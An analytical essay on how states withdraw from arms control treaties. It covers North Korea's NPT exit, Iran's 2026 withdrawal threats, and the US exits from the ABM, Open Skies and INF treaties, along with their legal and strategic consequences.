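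Lawyers disagree about whether and when North Korea left the treaty. North Korea gives the date as 11 January 2003. The Japanese scholar Masahiko Asada, whom Joyner quotes in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, argues for 10 April 2003, three months after the second announcement. Asada regards flaws in the notice, such as inadequate reasons or failure to reach every party, as procedural breaches that do not cancel the withdrawal. Others argue that North Korea never left, because its reasons did not meet the withdrawal clause's test or its notice was invalid.

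Asada's date seems the most sensible, because the notice period exists to give other states time to respond, and they had that time by April. Bunn and Timerbaev also accept that the missing three months mattered less once they had passed, and they object instead to North Korea's reasons for withdrawing. But if inadequate reasons make a withdrawal void, a state could be outside the treaty in every practical respect for decades and still count as a member, with only a divided Security Council to confirm it.

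The parties had political reasons to leave open whether North Korea's withdrawal had taken effect. Recognising it would have confirmed that a state could violate the treaty, leave and escape inspections. Insisting that North Korea was still a member would have started a dispute at conferences that work by consensus. At the parties' meeting in the spring of 2003, the chairman avoided the problem by keeping North Korea's nameplate himself, so that it was neither on the table nor officially removed. After North Korea's first nuclear test, the Security Council demanded that it retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the treaty, but this did not settle the question.

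### What North Korea had when it left

When the inspectors left, North Korea had a reactor that it said it could restart in one to two months, the plutonium plant, and about 8,000 used fuel rods from the 1994 unloading. The rods held enough plutonium for perhaps half a dozen bombs. The reactor first ran in 1986, the year after North Korea joined the treaty, so North Korea had produced all of that plutonium while it was a member.

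North Korea restarted the reactor in February 2003 and said in October that it had finished reprocessing the rods. It announced in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons, and it carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, less than four years after the withdrawal. The explosion was small, probably under a kiloton.

Proper notice would not have changed much. North Korea would have had a legal duty to admit inspectors until April, but it had already expelled them while it was indisputably bound by the treaty. The Agreed Framework probably achieved more, because it kept the fuel rods under seal for eight years.

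Ahlstrom writes that neither North Korea nor the United States, which left the ABM Treaty in 2002, suffered negative consequences for withdrawing, and fears that this will make it easier for other states to leave treaties. Ahlstrom is right about the consequences of withdrawal itself. The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea only after the country tested a weapon.

### Proposals to change the terms of exit

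Germany, France and the European Union circulated proposals on withdrawal before the treaty's 2005 review conference. Most would have kept the right to withdraw but made it less useful to a state that wanted nuclear weapons.

The simplest proposal was to inspect any state thoroughly as soon as it gave notice of withdrawal. A panel advising the United Nations secretary-general recommended this in December 2004, with the Security Council ordering the inspections if necessary. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, wanted the Council to go further and adopt a standing resolution that would automatically give inspectors wider powers if a state the agency had found in non-compliance gave notice. The Council has never adopted such a resolution, which would have its members agree to the rule before they knew which of their allies it would affect.

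A second proposal was that a withdrawing state should return or dismantle the nuclear equipment and material it had received for peaceful purposes. This proposal has made the most progress, because a supplier can write the requirement into its own export contracts without the consent of the treaty's other parties. American law has required such a right of return in nuclear cooperation agreements since 1978, and in 2009 the Security Council encouraged other exporters to do the same in resolution 1887. Some draft agreements on AI contain a similar duty to surrender equipment.

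But the rule would have done little in North Korea's case. North Korea had built the Yongbyon reactor itself from a published British design and fuelled it with its own uranium. Its engineers had also learned to run the plutonium plant, and no contract could have made the country give back that knowledge.

Safeguards could also continue after a state leaves the treaty. ASIL's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* explains that North Korea's agreement with the IAEA was to remain in force only "as long as" the country was party to the treaty. A valid withdrawal would therefore end both at once. An older kind of IAEA agreement covers particular reactors and materials whether or not the country belongs to the treaty. India and Pakistan, which never joined, accept inspections of some imported reactors under such agreements. Resolution 1887 urged exporters to require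 that safeguards on what they supply continue after a withdrawal, but this is only a recommendation and does not cover what a state builds for itself.

The last group of proposals would have guaranteed a collective response to withdrawal. Canada suggested a standing bureau that could convene the parties when a state gave notice, but the parties did not adopt the proposal. In resolution 1887, the Security Council promised to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay". This obliges the Council to discuss the notice, but any permanent member can still veto action.

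Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states, have opposed stricter rules. They argue that Article X gives every party a sovereign right to withdraw and that new conditions would amount to amending the treaty without following the amendment procedure. They also object to taking on further duties while the five recognised nuclear powers have not disarmed. Their legal point is strong. A formal amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear powers and every party then on the IAEA's board. It binds only the states that ratify it, so a government thinking of leaving could avoid the new conditions by not ratifying.

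The United States told the 2005 review conference that parties had a "sovereign right" to withdraw, which did not help the reformers. Bunn and Timerbaev consider this inconsistent with the US position when the treaty was negotiated. The conference produced no substantive agreement. In 2010 the conference's president recorded, on his own responsibility, that many states held a withdrawing party responsible for earlier violations and that states disagreed about how to interpret the right to withdraw. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document.

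### Iran's threat to leave

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan in June 2025 and began a second campaign on 28 February 2026, according to The Asian Age's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026). In March, Iranian lawmakers submitted an urgent bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, citing Article X (Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*). Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026) reported that parliament had not met since the strikes began.

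The threats became more serious in the autumn. On 1 November Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, suggested that Iran could withdraw if hostilities resumed, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who appoint the supreme leader, said that reviewing a possible withdrawal was an "unavoidable necessity". The supreme leader would have the final say, according to *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Naharnet.

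Iran has not given notice of withdrawal. On 23 November the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that nobody had told the ministry of a decision to withdraw and that Iran still considered itself bound by the treaty (Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*). Two days earlier a member of parliament, Abolfazl Zohrevand, had claimed that the strikes had already ended Iran's membership and that no announcement was necessary (TASS's *Iran actually no longer NPT member after strikes on its nuclear facilities*). Under the treaty, a party leaves by giving notice, and being attacked does not end its membership.

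Writing when Iran's main grievances were sanctions, cyber attacks and the killing of its scientists, Joyner argued that it could lawfully leave the NPT. Like Schwelb, he held that a withdrawing state may judge for itself whether its reasons are sufficient, as long as it does so in good faith. He added that Russia had not disputed the United States' right to leave the ABM Treaty, though he thought the American reasons fit that treaty's wording no better than Iran's fit Article X. Bunn and Timerbaev disagree. They think the duty to send reasons to the Security Council suggests that the Council may judge whether those reasons are adequate.

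Iran's case for withdrawal is stronger on either reading since the bombing. Attacks on nuclear sites that a member had placed under inspection are extraordinary and closely related to the treaty's subject, and they have already happened, as the clause requires. According to Nielsen and Simpson, Dean Rusk mentioned the outbreak of wars and the end of NATO as possible grounds for withdrawal in the 1960s.

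The main argument against Iran would be that it was leaving to escape its violations. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, a newsletter article, reports that the IAEA's board voted in September 2026 to refer Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance. Even if that finding is right, it would not prevent a withdrawal. But Iran would remain responsible for the earlier violations, and the Council could order it under the United Nations Charter to keep admitting inspectors. Such an order seems unlikely because Russia and China opposed the September vote.

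Three months' notice from Iran would give other governments less information than the drafters of Article X expected. Iran has enriched uranium to near weapons grade and is refusing inspectors access to the sites that were attacked, so nobody outside the country could check what it did during those months. Some Iranian politicians would rather not give notice yet. *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), from the Egyptian news site فيتو, reports that Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, said in September that senior officials had directed that Iran not leave. He thought Iran should withdraw only once it had a nuclear weapon, because announcing an exit would bring further harm. In that case Iran would have broken the treaty before it gave notice, too late for anyone to stop it from getting a weapon.

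## The United States leaves the ABM Treaty, 2001 to 2002

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles from 1972. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended six months later, on 13 June 2002. The United States followed the treaty's withdrawal terms, unlike North Korea when it announced for the second time, in January 2003, that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia accepted that the United States had the right to withdraw. People have since argued about the effects of the withdrawal and whether an American president may make such a decision alone.

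### Why two rivals gave up their defences

Under Article I, neither side could deploy ABM systems to defend its whole territory or lay the groundwork for doing so. At first each could protect two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area with 100 interceptors, the missiles that destroy incoming warheads. The Soviet Union chose Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota, where it shut its site in 1976.

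Article V covered technology that hardly existed. The parties agreed "not to develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land (quoted in Penney 2002, *Is that Legal?*). Laboratory research stayed legal because neither government could have checked what the other did indoors. Defences against short- and medium-range missiles were also legal, as long as neither party tested them against long-range ones.

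Each superpower relied on being able to strike back after a surprise attack. If a country has 1,000 warheads and expects 200 to survive such an attack, a rival's defence that can stop 150 would let only 50 through. The country then needs more or better missiles to deter its rival as well as before, which gives the rival a reason to enlarge the defence. Even a modest defence could blunt a weakened retaliation, which makes striking first look more attractive in a crisis. Boese reports in *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (2002), an article for the Arms Control Association's magazine, that most countries called the treaty a "cornerstone of strategic stability" because it made later cuts in offensive weapons easier to agree.

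The obvious objection to the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defense is that they deliberately left people undefended, and Senator Jon Kyl welcomed the exit for that reason. The policy also depends on an opponent who fears retaliation, and Bush argued for leaving because terrorists and small hostile states might not fear it.

### The search for a joint revision

American presidents had tried to loosen the treaty before. In October 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a "broad" interpretation that would have let it test space-based weapons, over the objections of Congress, the Soviet Union and NATO allies. President Clinton planned a small missile defence with interceptors in Alaska, where the treaty did not allow them, so he needed Russia to agree to an amendment. Russia refused, and in September 2000 Clinton left the decision to his successor.

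Bush wanted more than an amendment to the treaty. In July 2001, according to the Arms Control Association, his deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, named three steps that might soon breach it: starting construction at Fort Greely in Alaska, tracking a long-range target with a ship's radar, and using ABM and other radars together in a short-range test. Officials promised to postpone or change any test that would violate the treaty, and in October the Pentagon postponed several.

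Bush and President Vladimir Putin met five times between June and November 2001, the last time at Bush's ranch in Crawford, Texas. The United States repeatedly proposed that the two countries leave the treaty together, as Japan had proposed to the other naval powers in 1934 for the Washington Naval Treaty. Putin refused because he wanted to keep the treaty, as he explained in a statement that Lavrov (2001) sent to the United Nations in *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*.

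Government lawyers also considered suspending only the treaty's rules on development and testing. On 15 November, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty* (2001) that the president could do this under American law with or without Russia's consent. Suspension without consent would have been hard to defend under international law, because the treaty had no suspension clause and the United States was not accusing Russia of a material breach. Bush instead gave notice of withdrawal four weeks later.

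### The extraordinary events and Moscow's answer

The treaty had the standard supreme-interests clause, so the United States had to state the extraordinary events behind its decision. In its statement, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, it first noted that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist and that relations with Russia were now cooperative. It then said that a number of states and non-state groups had acquired weapons of mass destruction since 1972 or were seeking them, that some were prepared to use them against the United States, and that several states were developing long-range missiles to deliver them. The United States concluded that it had to develop, test and deploy missile defences.

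The government sent the notice to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. A 1997 memorandum would have made all four parties to the treaty as successors to the Soviet Union, but it had never entered into force. Notifying all four was a sensible precaution, since none could then claim that the United States had overlooked a party.

The stated events do relate to the treaty's subject, since ABM systems exist to stop long-range missiles. They fit the rest of the withdrawal clause less well. The clause requires "extraordinary events", but missile technology had been spreading gradually for decades. It also requires that these events "have jeopardized" a state's supreme interests, and the danger from North Korea or Iran lay mostly in the future. The longest-range missile North Korea had flight-tested, in 1998, could not reach the United States. The attacks of 11 September 2001, to which the notice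 alludes, were carried out with hijacked airliners, not missiles. The American case would have fit better under the wording Brazil unsuccessfully proposed for the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, which covered circumstances that "may arise".

None of this makes the exit unlawful. The clause leaves the judgment to the withdrawing state, and there is little reason to doubt that the administration believed in the threat it described. Penney, who criticised the decision in a law review, accepts that six months' notice technically met the treaty's requirement, but doubts that this settles the matter under customary international law and American law.

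Putin answered the same day. He acknowledged the right to withdraw in exceptional circumstances and did not dispute that such circumstances existed, but he called the decision mistaken. He said it did not threaten Russia's security because Russia had long been able to overcome missile defences. He asked for a legally binding agreement to cut each side to between 1,500 and 2,200 strategic warheads. Bush had already offered cuts to between 1,700 and 2,200 but had not asked for a treaty.

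### What the United States did with its freedom

The Pentagon spent the notice period preparing for the treaty's end and, as far as the public record shows, stayed within its limits. In January 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reorganised the missile defence programme under an agency with more freedom from the usual review of weapons purchases. In March, according to DVIDS's *Green Light Ahead for Missile Defense Program*, a senior official described plans for silos in Alaska that could serve in an emergency, but stressed that nobody had yet decided to deploy anything. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Prepares to Shake Off ABM Treaty* (2002) reports that the agency's director, Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, announced in May that silo construction would begin the day after the treaty ended.

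Officials broke ground at Fort Greely on 15 June, two days after the exit (Los Angeles Times' *Work Starts on 6 Missile Silos in Alaska*). Preparatory work had begun the year before, so the treaty may have held the project back less than this timing suggests. According to Boese, the site would have been legal if the Pentagon had built it strictly for testing.

| Step | Date | Position under the treaty |
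|---|---|---|
| Groundbreaking for six silos at Fort Greely | 15 June 2002 | Legal if only for testing |
| Ship's radar tracks a long-range target | 14 October 2002 | Banned |
| Bush announces deployment for 2004 and 2005 | 17 December 2002 | Arguably legal for 2004, but not for the ten ground-based interceptors added in 2005 |
| First interceptor in its silo | 22 July 2004 | Legal only as part of a test site |

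The October test was the first to use the freedom gained by withdrawing from the treaty. *Ground-Based Midcourse Defense Hits Again* (Boese 2002) describes how an interceptor launched from the Marshall Islands destroyed a mock warhead in space while the radar of a destroyer, the USS John Paul Jones, observed the test. The ship played no part in the interception. The Pentagon had planned the test for August but delayed it to replace rocket motors. Ten months after giving notice, the United States had therefore done only one thing that the treaty clearly prohibited, which was to observe a test with a ship's radar.

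The Missile Defense Agency lowered the first interceptor into its silo 31 months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal and 25 months after it left the treaty. The agency said the system was still not operational (Missile Defense Agency, 2004).

The pace of missile defense work depended on engineering. A year after the exit, Boese found in *Missile Defense Post-ABM Treaty* that the only system close to deployment was the one Bush had inherited from Clinton. It had hit its target in five of eight attempts, but every target carried a transponder, and the interceptor's tracking plan relied on its data. All eight tests used a substitute booster rocket because the real one was late. The Pentagon's chief tester reported that the system had "yet to demonstrate significant operational capability". Kadish told a conference in 2003 that the Bush administration had "taken our excuses away".

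The first interceptor would probably have arrived at about the same time even if the treaty had let the United States leave overnight. The Washington Naval Treaty's two-year notice period made little difference to the Yamato for a similar reason. But for 30 years the ABM Treaty had discouraged work that would have shortened the wait, because it banned tests of sea-based and space-based defences against long-range missiles. Engineers had to start some of that work in 2002, so the limits on testing slowed the programme more than the notice period did.

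### The loss of START II

The day after the exit, Russia's foreign ministry responded by declaring that Russia no longer considered itself bound by START II. The two countries had signed that treaty in 1993 to cut each side to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads. It would also have banned land-based intercontinental missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Such missiles are dangerous in a crisis because one attacking warhead can destroy several on the ground, which gives each side a reason to fire first.

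START II had never entered into force, so Russia had no treaty to withdraw from. But under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose before it takes effect, unless the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The Russian statement, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002), ended this duty immediately.

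Russia's parliament approved START II in April 2000. The approval law listed an American exit from the ABM Treaty among the extraordinary events that would entitle Russia to leave START II under its supreme-interests clause, according to the text in Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000). Russia also refused to let START II take effect until the United States approved a set of 1997 agreements clarifying the ABM Treaty, which it never did.

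Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, calls Russia's announcement more symbolic than substantive. Many Russian politicians had disliked START II because Russia kept a larger share of its warheads than the United States did on the missiles the treaty banned, and would have needed expensive replacements to keep up. They came to value START II mainly as leverage to save the ABM Treaty. After the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia could keep its old multiple-warhead missiles in service longer, which was cheaper than replacing them.

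### Did the exit cost anything?

The case that the withdrawal did little harm starts with the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, which Bush and Putin signed on 24 May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect. It committed each side to no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. In June, Wolfowitz wrote that he was fully confident leaving the ABM Treaty would not cause an arms race with Russia. Opponents had predicted that Russia would stop its cuts and that China would build more weapons, prompting India and then Pakistan to follow. A year later, Boese found that no country was known to have started or expanded a buildup in response. He also judged that leaving had brought the United States few benefits.

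The new treaty was a weak substitute for START II. It did not ban multiple-warhead missiles, and it had no inspections of its own, relying instead on those of the older START treaty, which was due to expire in 2009. Under its text, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty and Joint Statement* (2002), the treaty would expire on 31 December 2012, the same day the warhead limit was to take effect, so neither side would have had to respect the limit for longer than a day. Either party could also leave on three months' notice without citing extraordinary events.

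The claim that the exit drove later Russian weapons comes mainly from Putin. In a speech on 1 March 2018 he unveiled several new weapons, including a nuclear-armed underwater drone, a heavy missile called Sarmat, and a glider called Avangard. A rocket releases Avangard at very high speed, and the glider is hard to intercept because it steers on its way to the target. Putin presented the weapons as Russia's answer to the American exit (TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*). According to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, he added that he had warned the West in 2004 and that "no one listened".

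Avangard's history only partly supports him. *Avangard*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, dates the first Soviet work on such warheads to the mid-1980s. The British institute Chatham House writes that Russia revived the Soviet project after the American exit, and The Moscow Times (2020) reports that testing was under way from 1990 and that serious investment resumed in 2004. Progress was poor. The nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig, in an article listed in PONARS Eurasia's *Podvig* (2019), counted very few successful tests and thought Russia had nearly closed the programme about four years earlier. The first two Avangards went on duty at the end of 2019, seventeen and a half years after the exit.

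The US exit probably made it easier for Russia to fund a weapon that Soviet engineers had already begun. The timing of the project's revival fits this explanation, and a weapon built to evade interceptors makes more sense when the other side may build more of them. But Putin had good political reasons in 2018 to blame Washington for his own arms programme, and in 2001 he had said that Russia could already defeat a missile defence. Both claims might be true if he was worried about defences the United States could build later. The exit removed the treaty's limits on those defences, so Russian planners had to prepare for interceptors that did not yet exist. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on space-based interceptors, which Article V had banned.

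The end of the ban on multiple-warhead missiles seems the more concrete loss. From about 2010 Russia deployed the Yars, a new mobile missile of this kind that START II would have prohibited. But START II might have failed even if the United States had stayed in the ABM Treaty. The Clinton administration never sent the Senate one of the 1997 agreements, the memorandum on the Soviet Union's successors, so Russia's condition for START II was still unmet when Bush gave notice. The total number of deployed warheads on both sides continued to fall during the 2000s, and the numerical race of the Cold War did not return.

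### Who can decide to leave

The U.S. Constitution allows a president to make treaties only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, but it contains no provision on leaving them.

The question of whether a president can end a treaty without Congress reached the Supreme Court after Jimmy Carter announced in December 1978 that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan, on one year's notice, as part of recognising the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district court ruled for them, an appeals court ruled for Carter, and in December 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed, less than three weeks before the treaty was due to end. The justices in *Goldwater v. Carter* did not agree on a reason. Four thought the case raised a political question that courts should leave to the elected branches. Justice Lewis Powell thought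 the case came too early, because Congress as a body had not yet confronted the president. Only Justice William Brennan would have upheld Carter's decision, because of the president's power to recognise foreign governments.

The Office of Legal Counsel's 2001 memorandum argues that the power to end or suspend a treaty belongs to the president. The Constitution gives the president "the executive Power" without listing everything it includes, and the memorandum counts conducting foreign relations as part of that power. It treats the Senate's role in making treaties as an exception that should be read narrowly. On this reading, any treaty power the text does not assign stays with the president, as does the unwritten power to remove executive officials. The memorandum adds that Congress has mostly gone along with presidents who ended treaties.

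Opponents of a president's power to withdraw alone cite the Constitution's description of treaties as part of the "supreme Law of the Land". They argue that because a president cannot repeal a statute alone, he should not be able to cancel a treaty alone. The Constitution's text does not settle the dispute. The stronger argument for the president, at least in arms control, is that the Senate knew the country might leave when it approved a treaty with an exit clause. But the clause gives "each Party" the right to withdraw and does not specify who acts for the United States.

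The argument is weaker for suspension. The memorandum accepts that amending a treaty requires the Senate's consent but holds that suspending part of one does not. But suspending Article V indefinitely would have had much the same effect as an amendment deleting it. In January 2009 the office advised officials not to rely on its earlier reasoning that a president could suspend a treaty whenever he chose.

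Members of Congress tried once to stop the ABM withdrawal in court. On 11 June 2002, two days before it took effect, Representative Dennis Kucinich and 30 colleagues sued Bush and two cabinet secretaries. They argued that the president needed the approval of either two-thirds of the Senate or a majority in both houses to withdraw. The court did not act before the treaty ended, and on 30 December Judge John Bates dismissed *Kucinich v. Bush*. He held that individual legislators could not sue over an injury to Congress as an institution, and that the dispute was in any case a political question. The members had filed almost six months after the withdrawal notice, but an earlier suit would probably have been dismissed too.

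### Open Skies

In 2020 Congress had a law that supported its position. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory and limits the quality of the film or sensors they carry. It had 34 parties, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe. The Trump administration accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia, and of refusing a flight over a military exercise in 2019. European allies shared some of these complaints but wanted to keep the treaty.

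A defence act of December 2019 required the secretaries of state and defence to notify Congress at least 120 days before the United States gave notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. They also had to certify that leaving served national security and that they had consulted the other parties. The administration gave notice on 22 May 2020 without waiting the 120 days. In September the Office of Legal Counsel defended this decision, concluding that Congress could not constitutionally impose such a delay on the president's power to withdraw.

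If the administration had informed Congress on 22 May and waited the required 120 days, it could not have given notice before 19 September. The treaty's six-month notice period would then have run until March 2021, two months into Joe Biden's presidency. Biden had criticised the withdrawal as a candidate and could have revoked the notice with a letter. Instead the exit took effect on 22 November 2020, and he would have had to rejoin. In May 2021 his administration decided not to rejoin, citing Russian violations, so he might have let the withdrawal take effect anyway.

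In December 2023 Congress passed a stricter rule for NATO, barring presidents from withdrawing without either the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. That law would also be invalid under the reasoning of the 2020 opinion. A court might disagree, but someone with standing would have to sue before the notice period ended.

Russia left Open Skies a year after the United States. It had asked the remaining members to promise in writing that they would not pass images of Russia to Washington, and that Russia could still fly over American bases in Europe. When it did not get these assurances, it announced in January 2021 that it would begin withdrawing. Russian law gives parliament a vote on leaving treaties it has ratified, and both chambers approved the exit that spring, though neither was likely to defy the Kremlin. Russia gave notice on 18 June and ceased to be a party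 on 18 December 2021.

The other members have kept the treaty going without the two countries whose forces most of the flights were meant to watch. The US Air Force retired its two Open Skies aircraft in 2021, so the United States would also need new planes if it wanted to rejoin.

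## The end of the INF Treaty, 2014 to 2025

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, and on 2 August 2019 it withdrew. The alleged violation was the official reason for leaving, whereas Bush had no complaint about Russian compliance when he left the ABM Treaty. The United States tested a ground-launched missile of the banned range sixteen days after leaving the INF Treaty, but did not send one abroad for more than four years.

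### What the treaty eliminated

In the second half of the 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a missile with three warheads that could reach most of NATO's European members but not the United States. Some allies doubted that an American president would risk a Soviet strike on American cities to retaliate for an attack on Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 and offered the Soviet Union talks on limits. The Soviet Union suspended the talks when the first missiles arrived, returned in 1985, and accepted a complete ban on such missiles in 1987.

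According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692. The treaty's ban covered conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. Each side could keep the warheads and guidance systems for other uses. Inspectors visited missile sites in both countries until May 2001, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed.

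The treaty did not restrict missiles launched from ships or aircraft. This exemption allowed Russia to disguise its tests and later allowed the United States to resume testing quickly.

### The accusation and the denials

Because sea-launched missiles were legal, the treaty allowed either side to test them on land from a fixed launcher used only for tests. Daniel Coats, the American director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 how Russia had exploited this. It flew a cruise missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test could pass as legal if nobody knew that both used the same missile. The treaty measured a cruise missile's range by how far it could fly before its fuel ran out, so the short flights did not make the missile legal.

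Russia began testing the missile, which it calls the 9M729, in 2008, seven years after the treaty's inspections ended. The Obama administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and made the accusation public in July 2014. Some members of Congress suspected that the administration had kept quiet to protect its other arms control plans. Rose Gottemoeller, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, said that officials had at first assumed the missile was for ships or aircraft, which the treaty allowed. Press reports dated the first deployment to December 2016, and by the end of 2018 Russia had several battalions of the missile.

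Russia at first denied the accusation and complained that the Americans would not identify the missile. When the Americans published its name in late 2017, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but said it had flown less than 480 kilometres at its maximum range. In January 2019 the Russian military showed the missile's canister to foreign attachés and reporters. NATO officials stayed away, and American officials argued that nobody could tell from the canister how far the missile could fly.

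The United States never published its flight data, so outsiders had to trust its intelligence agencies. Its allies took a while to do so. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, called a violation "the most plausible assessment". In December the alliance's foreign ministers declared without qualification that the 9M729 missile violated the treaty.

Russia also accused the United States of three violations. Two of the accusations were weak. Russia objected to the target missiles used in US missile defence tests, but these carried no warheads and the treaty covered only weapons. It also claimed that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, but unlike a cruise missile, a drone takes off without a separate launcher and returns after releasing its weapons.

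The third accusation was about the missile defence site in Romania, which used a land-based version of the Mk-41, a launcher that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships. American officials replied that the Romanian version lacked the software and fire-control equipment for Tomahawks. The treaty's definition also favoured the United States, because a launcher counted only if it had launched, or was built to launch, a banned ground-launched missile. But Russia could not check the software from outside. In Geneva on 15 January 2019, it offered to demonstrate the 9M729's limits if the United States would demonstrate those of the Romanian launchers. The Americans refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting equipment.

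### Suspension and withdrawal on the same day

President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. According to press reports, Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, and other European leaders persuaded him to wait. On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply, during which the United States would not test, produce or deploy banned missiles.

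When the deadline passed on 2 February 2019, the United States took two legal steps. *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), a note in the American Journal of International Law, reprints the State Department's announcement. The United States suspended its obligations immediately under customary international law because of Russia's breach. It also gave six months' notice of withdrawal under Article XV, the supreme-interests clause, and named Russia's noncompliance as the extraordinary event.

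By both suspending the treaty and withdrawing from it, the United States set a fixed date for the treaty's end and could start work the treaty prohibited before then. If it had only withdrawn, it would have remained bound by every limit until August. Suspension alone would have lifted the limits at once but left the treaty in existence, and the legality of the suspension depended on a violation that Russia denied. Withdrawal did not require the United States to prove the violation.

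The Pentagon used that freedom cautiously. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reported that the Pentagon would begin making components for test missiles, which a spokeswoman said would have been "inconsistent with our obligations" before 2 February. She added that the work was "designed to be reversible" if Russia complied before August. Reversible work fits the duty not to obstruct the resumption of a suspended treaty. The United States did not fly a banned missile until the treaty had ended.

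A suspension releases both sides, so on the American theory Russia no longer had to comply with the treaty either. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the same day and promised a "symmetrical" response. The treaty remained in force for another six months without restraining either country.

The American government could have terminated the treaty outright for material breach. Giving notice of withdrawal instead left Russia a formal chance to save the treaty by destroying the missiles, and the United States could easily have revoked the notice. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019) concludes that neither government made a serious effort to save the treaty after Trump's announcement in October 2018.

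Russia could have raised two legal objections. Pompeo gave 60 days' notice instead of the Vienna Convention's usual three months, although it is doubtful that this exact period binds a country outside the Convention. The INF Treaty had also gained parties when the Soviet Union broke up, which arguably made it subject to the stricter rules for multilateral treaties, but the exception for breaches that affect every party would probably have covered the United States.

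Congress did not resist withdrawal from the INF Treaty as it later resisted withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. In the defence act for 2019, it had already stated its view that Russia's breach entitled the United States to suspend the INF Treaty.

### From the first test to the first deployment

The treaty banned producing and flight-testing the missiles it covered but allowed research and design. In December 2017 the Pentagon announced a review of concepts for a conventional ground-launched missile and told Russia that it would stop if Russia complied. Congress authorised $58 million for 2018, part of it for defences against Russian missiles, and $48 million for 2019 for research on a conventional missile. On the day of the exit, the new defence secretary, Mark Esper, said that the programmes were still "in the early stages" because the United States had kept to the treaty (Esper 2019,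 *Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty*).

The first test nevertheless took place on 18 August at San Nicolas Island, California. The missile flew more than 500 kilometres from a mobile ground launcher, according to DSIAC's *DoD Conducts Ground Launch Cruise Missile Test* (2019). Dahlgren's *US Conducts Post-INF Ground-Launched Missile Test* (2019) identifies it as a Tomahawk fired from an Mk-41 launcher. The United States already had both the missile and the launcher and needed only to combine them on land, which the treaty had forbidden. In February, Putin had similarly told his military to prepare a ground-launched version of the Kalibr, a naval cruise missile. The Arms Control Association's *INF Treaty Suspension Opens the Door to New Missile Pursuits* reports that this version might be ready by the end of 2019.

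The test proved that an Mk-41 on land could fire a Tomahawk, which was the basis of Russia's complaint about the launchers in Romania. This made Russia's suspicion look more reasonable than American officials had allowed, although the test did not prove that the Romanian launchers could fire Tomahawks without new software and equipment.

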